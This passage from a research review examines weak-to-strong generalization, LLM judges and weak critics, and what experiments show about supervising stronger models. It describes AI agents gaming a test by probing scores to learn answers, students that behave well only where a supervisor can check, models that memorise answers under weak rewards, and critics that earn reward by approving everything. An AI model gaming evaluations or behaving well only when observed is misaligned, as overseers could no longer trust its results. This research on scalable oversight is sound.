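So tasks with a stated norm do differ from tasks with a hidden answer, but a judge can still fail at the former by applying the standard it learned in training, even if it understands both the request and the policy. More solving ability would not fix that. Knowledge still matters when the request itself is obscure, and explaining new slang to the judges improved their verdicts.

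### Training for one role and testing the other

Training a model either to solve or to judge, then testing it on both, is a more direct way to find out whether one ability produces the other. Comparisons between existing models cannot show this.

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, to judge answers. Each of the 40,000 training examples contained an image, a question and two answers. The model was rewarded when it reasoned about the answers and reached the same preference as a human or GPT-based labeller. It was never rewarded for answering a question itself.

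The model's judging score rose from 61 to 68 per cent, and it also became better at solving problems. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.7 per cent over its original performance, or about three percentage points. Excluding the two judging tests from that average hardly changes it. The same training improved solving by less than one point in a model that had already learned to reason about images.

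The critic training may have taught solving in two ways. It rewarded careful reasoning about images, which helps with both judging and solving. It also showed the model thousands of good answers and rewarded it for identifying them. The result therefore shows that the two abilities have something in common, but not that models judge answers by solving the problems themselves.

Training models only to solve had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues tested four existing versions of the same Qwen model that had been trained this way. Three of the four had become clearly better at reasoning about images, but all four had become worse judges, scoring 60, 57, 54 and 32 per cent against the original model's 61. The model with the lowest score may no longer have followed the instructions for judging. A model can evidently get better at solving while getting worse at judging, at least when it is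 not also trained to judge.

### Why the correlation does not show that solving is required

Larger models with more training have more knowledge, interpret text more accurately and make fewer errors. These improvements help with both solving and judging, so the two abilities would rise together even if no judge ever worked out its own answer.

A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would solve a ten-step problem 60 per cent of the time. Suppose it also judges other people's solutions by checking each step with the same 5 per cent error rate, and approves a solution only if every step looks right. It would approve 60 per cent of correct solutions and about 3 per cent of those with one faulty step, which gives an AUC of 0.78. A weaker model that gets 80 per cent of steps right would solve 11 per cent of the problems and have an AUC of 0.54.

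The latent-solver formula, which assumes that the judge works out its own answer and compares, predicts AUCs of 0.80 and 0.55 for these two models on free-text questions. Both accounts therefore predict a strong correlation between solving and judging, and no study described here could distinguish an AUC of 0.78 from one of 0.80.

The two accounts lead to different predictions for a model that can check every step of a solution but cannot come up with the steps. Such a model solves nothing, so on the latent-solver account it should judge at chance. If it judges by checking steps, it would keep its AUC of 0.78. To separate the accounts, researchers would need to find or train models that are much better at following solutions than at finding them, then test them as judges on problems they never solve.

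## Experiments that train strong models on weaker models' labels

A supervisor that provides labels has to solve the task itself, whereas a judge may be able to check steps that it could not have found. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested what a much stronger model learns from a weak model's labels. The weak model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

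### The design and the measure

The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels a new set of examples.
3. The researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

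The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60 per cent, the student's is 75 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50 per cent. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

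The measure is unstable when the gap is small. If the ceiling in this example were 62 per cent, a one-point change in the student's accuracy would move the PGR by 50 points. The measure also doesn't account for what the student could do before training. If the student could already answer 75 per cent of the questions when simply asked, the labels added nothing, but the PGR is still 50 per cent.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

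All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, students nearly always did better than their supervisors. The PGR was above 20 per cent even for the widest gaps between student and supervisor, and often above 50 per cent for the largest students.

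In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when student and supervisor were close in size. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. The worst results came from reward modelling, in which the student learned to predict which of several chatbot answers people preferred. The PGR was usually about 10 per cent and almost never above 20.

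Burns and colleagues did not settle why the tasks differed so much, but some of their other experiments offer clues. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels, so the skill was easy to bring out. In reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without people's preferences between answers, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points, perhaps because it made the relevant features more prominent in the student.

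In chess, the problem seems to have been the large gap between the labelling model and the model it trained. Burns and colleagues got better results when the smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next size up, and so on. This procedure helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

Training for too long reduced the student's accuracy. In reward modelling with a wide gap between the two models, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the labels. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment requires true labels. Adding more examples labelled by the weaker model can also hurt. Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory predicts this for simple models, and they cite large experiments with language models in which the added examples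 eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on language tasks was a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write it as training towards a mixture of two answers:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

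Here $w$ is the probability of "yes" in the supervisor's label, $\hat{s}$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training would pull the student down to 0.3, which means "no". The confidence loss rounds the student's answer to 1 and sets the target at 0.65, so the student still answers "yes".

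With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, though small students did slightly worse than with ordinary training. The method relies on the student's own answers being good, and it can make the student worse when they are not. When Lang, Huang and Li used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters, the confidence loss raised the PGR on science questions from 46 to 61 per cent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered the PGR from 4 to −11 per cent, meaning the student ended up less accurate than GPT-2.

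Even without the confidence loss, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to memorise them. In a first test with artificial errors, students improved more when the errors were harder to imitate, as one would expect from the misfit theorem.

### Using the supervisor only where the student needs it

Lang, Huang and Li replace the fixed mixture with a choice for each question. They use true labels from other datasets to train the student to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. If the predicted chance is above 80 per cent, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

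The table gives the PGR, in per cent, for the 14-billion-parameter student.

| Supervisor | Questions | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 46 | 61 | 65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 4 | −11 | 15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense) | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45 | 59 | 71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18 | 33 | 41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21 | 21 | 45 |

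Selective labelling did best in every row, but in four of the six it recovered less than half the gap. It also needs true labels for some related task, so it is better suited to a field where people can check the easy questions than to one where they can check nothing.

### Predicting which labels are right

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look for reliable labels by examining the supervisor instead of the student. They train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal state as it finishes an answer, whether that answer is right. The network learns from questions with known answers, and in most tests it then scores the supervisor's labels on a different set of questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

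The table compares this with training on the same number of the supervisor's labels chosen at random, and on the same number of true labels. All figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's score | Student before training | After random weak labels | After trusted weak labels | After true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
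| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On general knowledge, students trained on trusted labels did about as well as students trained on true ones. The second row also shows that the PGR can be misleading. The student's PGR was 83 per cent after training on random weak labels, but it was already 81 per cent before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the untrained student. On that measure, training on random weak labels recovered 12 per cent of the possible gain, and training on trusted labels recovered 96 per cent.

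The supervisor scored only 4.3 per cent, which makes the maths result look more surprising than it is. That score comes from the test, which used problems from a hard American competition. The student trained on different problems, for which 69 per cent of the trusted labels were right. Random labels also produced most of the improvement, and choosing the labels carefully added only 0.6 points.

In chess, the Qwen student did better with trusted labels than with true ones. The trust network mostly picked easier puzzles, while the true labels were for puzzles chosen at random. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but gave them true labels, the student scored 43.6 per cent, so the advantage came almost entirely from the choice of puzzles. The OLMo student trained on trusted labels remained far behind the one trained on true labels. The trust networks also worked less well when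 the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Searching for better methods automatically

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to learn to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, using labels from a model with half a billion parameters. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23 per cent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, running in parallel for five days, reached 97 per cent at a cost of about $18,000.

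One of the simpler methods kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data. One criterion was whether an example's nearest neighbours in that representation had the same label. The method reached 75 per cent, and it applies the theoretical idea that a student can correct a wrong label surrounded by right ones.

The 97 per cent may be too high, because the agents could submit predictions for the test questions without limit and see each score. Some learned the right answer to a doubtful question by submitting both labels and seeing which raised the PGR. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks, judging solutions to maths and programming problems. The best method worked on both. The other, which relied on the student's untrained judgments, worked on maths but failed on programming, where those judgments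 were much weaker.

They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, but it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own judgments well enough. On present evidence, near-complete recovery is possible on particular datasets, but the methods that achieve it do not transfer reliably.

### Passing on an improvement instead of answers

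A weak model's answers reflect both what it has learned and the limits of its size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a way to pass on only the first. Developers run reinforcement learning on a small model, using problems whose answers a program can check. They then compare the small model before and after that training, and reward the larger student for writing the tokens that became more likely:

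$$\text{reward} = \log\frac{\text{probability after training}}{\text{probability before training}}$$

Suppose training raised the small model's probability of writing "check" at some point in a solution from 10 to 30 per cent. The student then gets a reward of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, for writing "check" there. It gets no reward for a token whose probability stayed the same, however high that probability is. The student can therefore learn a useful habit, such as checking its work, without copying the small model's poor arithmetic.

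*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) combines the same kind of comparison with a program that checks the student's own answers. The program's checks determine which changes to make to the student, and the weak model's improvement only strengthens changes in the same direction. Students learned faster than with existing methods and surpassed their weak teachers. Their answers stayed closer in style to those of models trained with the checking program alone than to those of the weak teachers.

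Both methods depend at some stage on a program that checks answers. They show that a weak model can make training cheaper, but not that it can stand in for a competent source of feedback when there isn't one.

### From easy problems to hard ones

If people or weak models can reliably label only easy problems, a developer could train the student on those and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Burns and colleagues called this easy-to-hard generalization. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that supervision on easy tasks can help on hard ones, as did Zhiqing Sun and colleagues the same year. Where this works, a supervisor needs to be competent only at the easy problems.

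The chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues are a partial test because the trust network favoured easy puzzles. The researchers built a comparison set with the same mix of difficulty but with the supervisor's unfiltered labels. Training on this set instead of puzzles of every difficulty raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 27.0 to 29.7 per cent but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's from 38.1 to 35.9. Easy puzzles alone therefore did not help the larger student. It improved when the easy puzzles had mostly correct labels, and the improvement carried over to test puzzles that the trust network had not selected.

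In maths, the trust network learned to recognise right answers on a relatively easy set of problems, and this ability carried over to judging labels for harder problems. Lang, Huang and Li similarly report that students' predictions of what they know remained useful on harder questions than those the students had learned from.

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the training problems were easy to medium, and part of the test used harder problems. One method did well on the harder ones and another did not, so success depended on the method as well as on the supervisor's labels.

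### Unfamiliar data

New data can differ from what a supervisor knows in ways other than difficulty. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had supervisors trained on ordinary photographs label photographs with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, then trained stronger students on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor.

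A strong student can turn a supervisor's frequent mistake into a universal one through the same smoothing that lets students correct random errors. Suppose a supervisor labels 60 per cent of dogs in fog as wolves. A student that treats all foggy dogs alike will follow the majority of the labels and call every one a wolf. Its accuracy on these dogs falls to zero, while the supervisor still gets 40 per cent right.

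Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors trained from different random starting points. They perform about equally well on familiar data, but some are much better than others on unfamiliar data. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then adjusts both the student's parameters and the weight given to each supervisor, without using any true labels. The best supervisor usually received the most weight.

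RAVEN improved on the best alternative method by 55 per cent in classifying images, 57 per cent in classifying text and 33 per cent in learning preferences. It needs at least one supervisor that performs adequately on the new data. If all the supervisors make the same mistake, the examples they agree on will contain it too.

### Supervisors with different skills

A supervisor may also have knowledge that the student lacks. Goel and colleagues tested this with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar each student's answers were to its supervisor's, adjusting for accuracy. Students gained much more on tasks where their answers were less similar to the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflected the accuracy gap between supervisor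 and student. With that gap held constant, it shrank to −0.35 but remained statistically significant.

The average accuracies show that these supervisors were weak only in size.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Best possible combination of the supervisor and the student trained on true labels | 89.2% |

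The supervisors had trained on true labels for each task, so they were better at it than the untrained students. The results are therefore better evidence about small specialists teaching large generalists than about supervisors that are worse at the task than their students.

The last row of the table counts a question as answerable if either model gets it right. This gives a higher ceiling than the usual one because the supervisors correctly answered some questions that the student missed even after training on true labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 46 per cent against the usual ceiling and 33 per cent against the higher one.

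To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues looked at the questions on which the supervisor and the student trained on true labels disagreed. When the supervisor was wrong and that student was right, the weakly supervised student was right 72 per cent of the time. It could not have copied those answers from the supervisor, so they are signs of elicitation. In the reverse case, the weakly supervised student was right 42 per cent of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

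The 42 per cent figure probably overstates how much knowledge passed to the student. Two training runs of the same model give different answers, so a second student trained on true labels would also get some of these questions right. That share would be a fairer baseline than zero, but the published comparison does not include a second student.

A developer with several supervisors has to decide which of them to believe. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to mark each step of an argument about how cells respond when a gene is suppressed. Several weak labellers mark the steps, and the method chooses labels by how far the labellers agree on a given step and on similar ones. This gave competitive results with fewer labels. However, most of the labellers had seen the correct final answer, so they did not have to solve the problem. Agreement is also weaker evidence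 when labellers share errors. Li and Cai have shown that even a supervisor's true accuracy is not the same as its value to a student.

### Good behaviour only where the supervisor can see

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) considers whether a strong student might behave well in areas its weak supervisor knows and badly in areas the supervisor doesn't know. An average score across all areas can hide this difference.

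Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse to help people make illegal drugs, and the supervisor recognises many of these drugs but not amphetamine. Its labels reward refusals for the drugs it recognises. A student that has learned the intended rule will also refuse to help with amphetamine, but one that has learned only to produce what the supervisor rewards may help, especially if training also rewards helpfulness. Both students behave the same way on every request that the supervisor can label correctly, so its labels cannot be used to distinguish them.

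*Super(ficial)-alignment* calls this deception, but it could happen without any intent to deceive, because the narrower rule fits the labels just as well. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern that future models could copy human supervisors' mistakes more easily than the students in these experiments copied a small model's mistakes. Future models will have read a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people would say.

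Goel and colleagues' figure of 72 per cent is mildly reassuring because it comes from questions that the supervisor got wrong. But those were ordinary language questions, and training gave the student no incentive to answer them incorrectly. A proper test would give the student an incentive to misbehave and score it separately on cases where the supervisor cannot recognise the misbehaviour.

### Whether pretraining had already taught the skill

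Pretraining may already have taught the student everything that the weak labels appear to teach. Burns and colleagues designed their experiments expecting the supervisor to bring out what the student already knew, and noted that their models had very probably read science questions similar to those in the tests. They worried that this made the results too optimistic, because a future model's most advanced abilities may not have appeared in any text it read and may be harder to bring out.

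Several results support the objection. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues described earlier, only students with enough pretraining outperformed their supervisors. In the general-knowledge tests, the OLMo student scored 31 points higher than its supervisor before training on any labels.

In the chess experiment, the Qwen supervisor solved only 6.9 per cent of the test puzzles, so most of its randomly chosen labels were presumably wrong. A student trained on them nevertheless solved 38.1 per cent. The student probably learned what kind of answer to give, since it could hardly have learned that much chess from mostly wrong moves. Its score of zero before training probably reflected the way the test was set up.

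A model's existing abilities also matter in reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with very few problems, with noisy rewards, or with rewards that did not use true answers. Some models quickly reached high rewards by memorising answers, and their written reasoning did not support their conclusions. These models learned to generalise only after fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help.

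Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images alone by a method called DINO. The students had never seen a category label in pretraining, but they became much more accurate than AlexNet. A student can therefore surpass its supervisor without having seen anyone perform the task. However, the labels may not have taught the students to tell kinds of objects apart. DINO training had probably already given images of the same kind of object similar internal features, so the students only had to learn the groups' names from the labels.

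Fine-tuning a student on weak labels can also make the right answer easier to read from its internal features. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a language model's features, using true labels, and it was right 72 per cent of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a classifier trained in the same way reached 78 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. The model may have learned something new from the weak labels, or knowledge it already had may have become easier to reach.

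The image classifiers of Oh and colleagues, described earlier, had no pretraining and still outperformed their supervisor, so elicitation is not the only possible explanation. But those were small networks on simple tasks, and none of the language-model experiments above used a student without pretraining.

To settle whether weak labels can teach a large model a new skill or only elicit one it already has, researchers could test a skill that pretraining could not have covered, such as a newly invented card game whose rules do not follow from those of any known game. They would first confirm that the large model cannot pick winning moves better than chance, however they prompt it. They would then train a small model on true labels until it was right, say, 70 per cent of the time, and train the large model on the small model's choices. If weak labels only elicit existing skills, the large model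 should stay near chance. If it reached 70 per cent, it would have learned a new skill from the labels, and if it reached 85 per cent, it would also have corrected some of the small model's mistakes.

Even then, the large model could correct only mistakes that break a regular pattern. If the small model had learned an arbitrary rule backwards, such as which of two suits beats the other, the large model could not detect the error from the labels or from its earlier knowledge.

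## Experiments in which weaker models write critiques for stronger ones

Jin and colleagues propose using weak models as critics of strong ones instead of as labellers or judges, because a critic can comment without committing to an answer, while a labeller cannot. The strong model can ignore a comment such as "check lists of even length" if its function already handles such lists.

### A small critic and a larger student

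The first experiments involved no training. The student answered a question, a smaller model (the critic) commented on the answer, and the student revised it after reading the comment. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised Phi-4-14B on GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, a test of following instructions about the form of an answer, such as a minimum length. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Qwen3-1.7B could solve only 40 per cent of these problems by itself.

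Jin and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the critiques matters. For each question, they picked one critique and gave it to the student with each of the student's answers to that question. Where the experiment had produced such critiques, the "best" ones had turned a wrong answer right and the "worst" ones had turned a right answer wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one right final answer.

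| Test | Tries | Student alone | With weak critic | Best critiques | Worst critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 1 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
| IFEval | 16 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| AIME | 1 | 71.7 | 75.0 | – | – |
| AIME | 16 | 86.7 | 90.0 | – | – |

With the critic, the AIME score on the first try rose from 43 to 45 out of 60 problems. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much, and the critic made no difference with two or four tries.

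On GPQA Diamond, the first-try gain is about three questions out of 198. The gain over sixteen tries is larger but hard to interpret, because sixteen random guesses would include the right option on 99 per cent of these questions. The comments may have made the student's answers more varied without making them more accurate. Jin and colleagues take the success of the best critiques as a sign that good advice carries over from one answer to another, but a critique that named the right option would carry over too.

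The IFEval gain is too large to be luck. Extra sampling does not explain it either, since the student alone got at least one of two answers right on only 68.0 per cent of the questions. But even the worst critiques raised the first-try score to 68.3 per cent, achieving nearly two thirds of the gain from ordinary ones. (It is unclear why the best and worst critiques differ with one try, when there should be only one to choose from.) With sixteen tries, where there was a real choice, the worst critiques still produced 10 of the 13 points gained. If the worst critiques help almost as much as ordinary ones, much of the benefit probably comes from rereading the instructions alongside a draft.

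Jin and colleagues could have tested this explanation by asking the student to revise with no critique or an empty one, but they report no such comparison.

### What a second look achieves without good advice

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, ran a comparison of this kind, using drafts instead of critiques. A stronger model reviewed and improved a weaker model's answer. In one control it answered the question alone, and in another it reviewed a dummy draft that had the right format but no content. The total gain over the weaker model then splits into three parts:

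$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{(\text{alone} - \text{weak model})}_{\text{solving it again}} + \underbrace{(\text{dummy} - \text{alone})}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{(\text{real draft} - \text{dummy})}_{\text{content}}$$

On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3 per cent. A Gemini Flash model scored 87.4 per cent when it revised GPT-4o-mini's drafts, compared with 89.9 alone and 90.4 with the dummy draft, so GPT-4o-mini's drafts did not raise its score. In a second pair of models, the stronger model scored 4.5 points higher with the weaker model's draft than with the dummy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

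In programming, asking the stronger model to review an empty stub of code, instead of just asking it for a program, raised its score by 26 points in one pair of models and 43 in the other. Ning and colleagues suggest that the stub led the model to submit a complete program with its input and output in the expected form. The stronger model scored significantly lower when it reviewed real drafts from the weaker model than when it reviewed the empty stub, apparently because it kept the drafts' faulty structure. In one pair, the harm was greater on harder problems.

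These results show that the format of a revision task can by itself change a score substantially, so a gain after criticism is weak evidence that the criticism was good. The results involve drafts rather than critiques, though, and a student may find it easier to discard a bad comment than a bad program.

### Models that criticise themselves

When a model reviews its own work, the critic and the student are equally competent. Early studies reported success, but Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models reasoning without outside feedback often failed to correct themselves and could get worse. The same year, Stechly and colleagues showed that repeated sampling and selection could explain apparent gains from iterative prompting, regardless of the critiques' content.

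Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) confirm this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, in which they asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and a group of non-expert annotators to answer questions and then reconsider their answers. On multiple-choice maths, the models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points, while the people's average rose from 83 to 88 per cent. When the task was to guess the rating that accompanied a film review, all five models' guesses moved further from the true rating, while the people's moved closer. Two GPT-5 models followed the same pattern as the older ones.

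Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by conditioning on its own earlier answer, because that answer adds no outside information. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the annotators received no outside information either. They may have hurried the first time and noticed mistakes on a second reading.

The annotators also revised the models' answers, and on balance did not make them worse. This was true even for film ratings, where the average annotator's first attempts were less accurate than the models'. This is a small example of weaker reviewers helping stronger authors, though the annotators could leave an answer unchanged, and combining two independent estimates is often more accurate than using either alone. Models that revised one another's ratings mostly made them worse, because they pulled each rating towards the one they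 would have given.

There is some evidence that writing out a critique helps. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compares self-revision with and without a separate critique, the control missing from the experiments with Phi-4 and Qwen3, and reports that the critique improved results in most settings. The effect was largest for the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rose from 55.6 to 58.0 per cent on a set of 500 maths problems and solved about two more problems on each of two small competition sets. The student wrote its own critiques, so the experiment does not show what a weaker model's critique would add.

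### Training the student on filtered critiques

Jin and colleagues also tried to train the student to keep the benefit without the critic. In each round of training, the student writes eight answers to every question, the weak critic comments on each, and the student revises. A comment stays in the training set only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a rubric check for relevance and usefulness. After the student's weights change, it writes new answers with new mistakes, and the critic comments on those.

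As described earlier, the student then learns to match, without the comment $c$, the token probabilities it gives with the comment in view. For a question $x$ and the student's original answer $y$, the method minimises

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\big\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the student has written the part of a median function that sorts the list. With "check lists of even length" in view, it might give a 60 per cent probability to testing the length next, compared with 10 per cent without. Training moves the 10 per cent towards the 60.

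Without a critic, Phi-4-14B's score on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent and was still 68.7 at the end of training. This 7.1-point gain is about two thirds of what the model had gained from seeing the critic's comments.

The science results were much weaker. Qwen3-4B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, was trained on 129 GPQA questions and tested on 121 others. It scored 38.2 per cent before training, peaked at 42.7 after six rounds, and ended at 39.3 after ten. The peak is the highest of ten scores on the same test questions, and chance could move each score by about a point. Without an answer key, a developer would not have known when to stop training.

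The filter is a more serious problem for the claim that a weak model can supervise a strong one. It checks whether each revised answer is correct, which the critic could not have done, so the reliable part of the supervision comes from the answer key. The filter also keeps comments on answers that were already right, as long as the revision is still right and the comment passes the rubric. The filter could not run in the setting that motivates the method, where neither people nor weak models can tell which answers are right.

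Jin and colleagues do not compare their student with one trained directly on the answer key or with one trained on revisions made without comments. The IFEval result shows that a student can absorb the effect of revision, but not how much the critic contributed to that effect.

### Critics trained on what their comments achieve

Researchers can instead use an answer key to train the critic, which can then work on new problems without one. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, CTRL, that does this for programming.

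The critic was Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate critiques written using the results of running the faulty program, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the critic wrote several comments on the same program, and a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-Coder revised the program in response to each one. A comment earned a reward if the revised program passed all its tests. During evaluation, the critic had no access to the tests.

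The table shows what happened after one round of comments. GPT-4o was the stronger student on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, where it solved 20.6 per cent alone and Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9. On LiveCodeBench they were nearly equal, at 32.3 and 30.5 per cent. (The published rates must be shares of all answers, since only then do they add up to the changes in score. The table converts them to fix rates and break rates.)

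| Problems | Student | Critic | Fix rate | Break rate | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder | Itself | 2.5% | 23.1% | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o | 5.3% | 26.1% | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder | Trained Qwen | 5.1% | 10.8% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o | Itself | 2.9% | 9.4% | 20.6% | 21.0% |
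| CodeContests | GPT-4o | Untrained Qwen | 4.4% | 18.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o | Trained Qwen | 6.3% | 12.4% | 20.6% | 23.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | Itself | 4.0% | 0.6% | 32.3% | 34.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | Untrained Qwen | 5.8% | 2.8% | 32.3% | 35.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | Trained Qwen | 3.2% | 3.3% | 32.3% | 33.4% |

On CodeContests, the trained critic helped GPT-4o, which solved more than twice as many problems as the critic did. With the critic's comments, GPT-4o fixed about twice as many of its wrong programs as it did with its own critiques, which outweighed a slightly higher rate of breaking correct ones. Averaged over five runs, GPT-4o solved four more of the 165 problems, and after five rounds of comments it solved 25.5 per cent. A second attempt alone does not explain the result, because GPT-4o also revised its programs after its own critiques.

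On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one. On a third, easier set, where GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of the problems, the trained critic broke very few programs but fixed so few that the score barely changed. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4o scored 43.5 per cent alone, 44.4 after its own critique and 44.8 after the trained critic's.

The benefits were clearer when Qwen2.5-Coder was the student. With the trained critic, it scored 11.8 per cent on CodeContests, the same as when it wrote its own critiques using the test results. Training the critic had apparently made up for some of the information that running the code would have given.

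Xie and colleagues also tried untrained critics of three sizes, which could see the results of running the programs. Their figures do not support their conclusion that critics weaker than the student typically did harm. Of the three pairings with a smaller critic, one lowered the student's score by 9 per cent, one left it unchanged and one raised it by 30 per cent. Each change probably amounts to three problems at most, so the results support no firm conclusion either way.

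### Rewarding results without rewarding judgment

CTRL's reinforcement learning stage greatly reduced the break rate but hardly improved the critic's ability to tell working programs from faulty ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, imitating the informed critiques raised that ability from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in maths and investigated its cause.

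They trained critics with three rewards that depended on the student's revised answer. One reward was 1 if the revision was right. Another was the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision. Critics trained on either of these became too conservative. They left right answers intact but fixed few wrong ones. The two rewards differ only by whether the first answer was right, which the critic cannot influence, so it makes sense that they had the same effect.

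A critic can get much of the first reward without judging anything. The student in this experiment was right about 66 per cent of the time, so a critic that approved every answer would receive an average reward of about 0.66 if the student left its answers unchanged.

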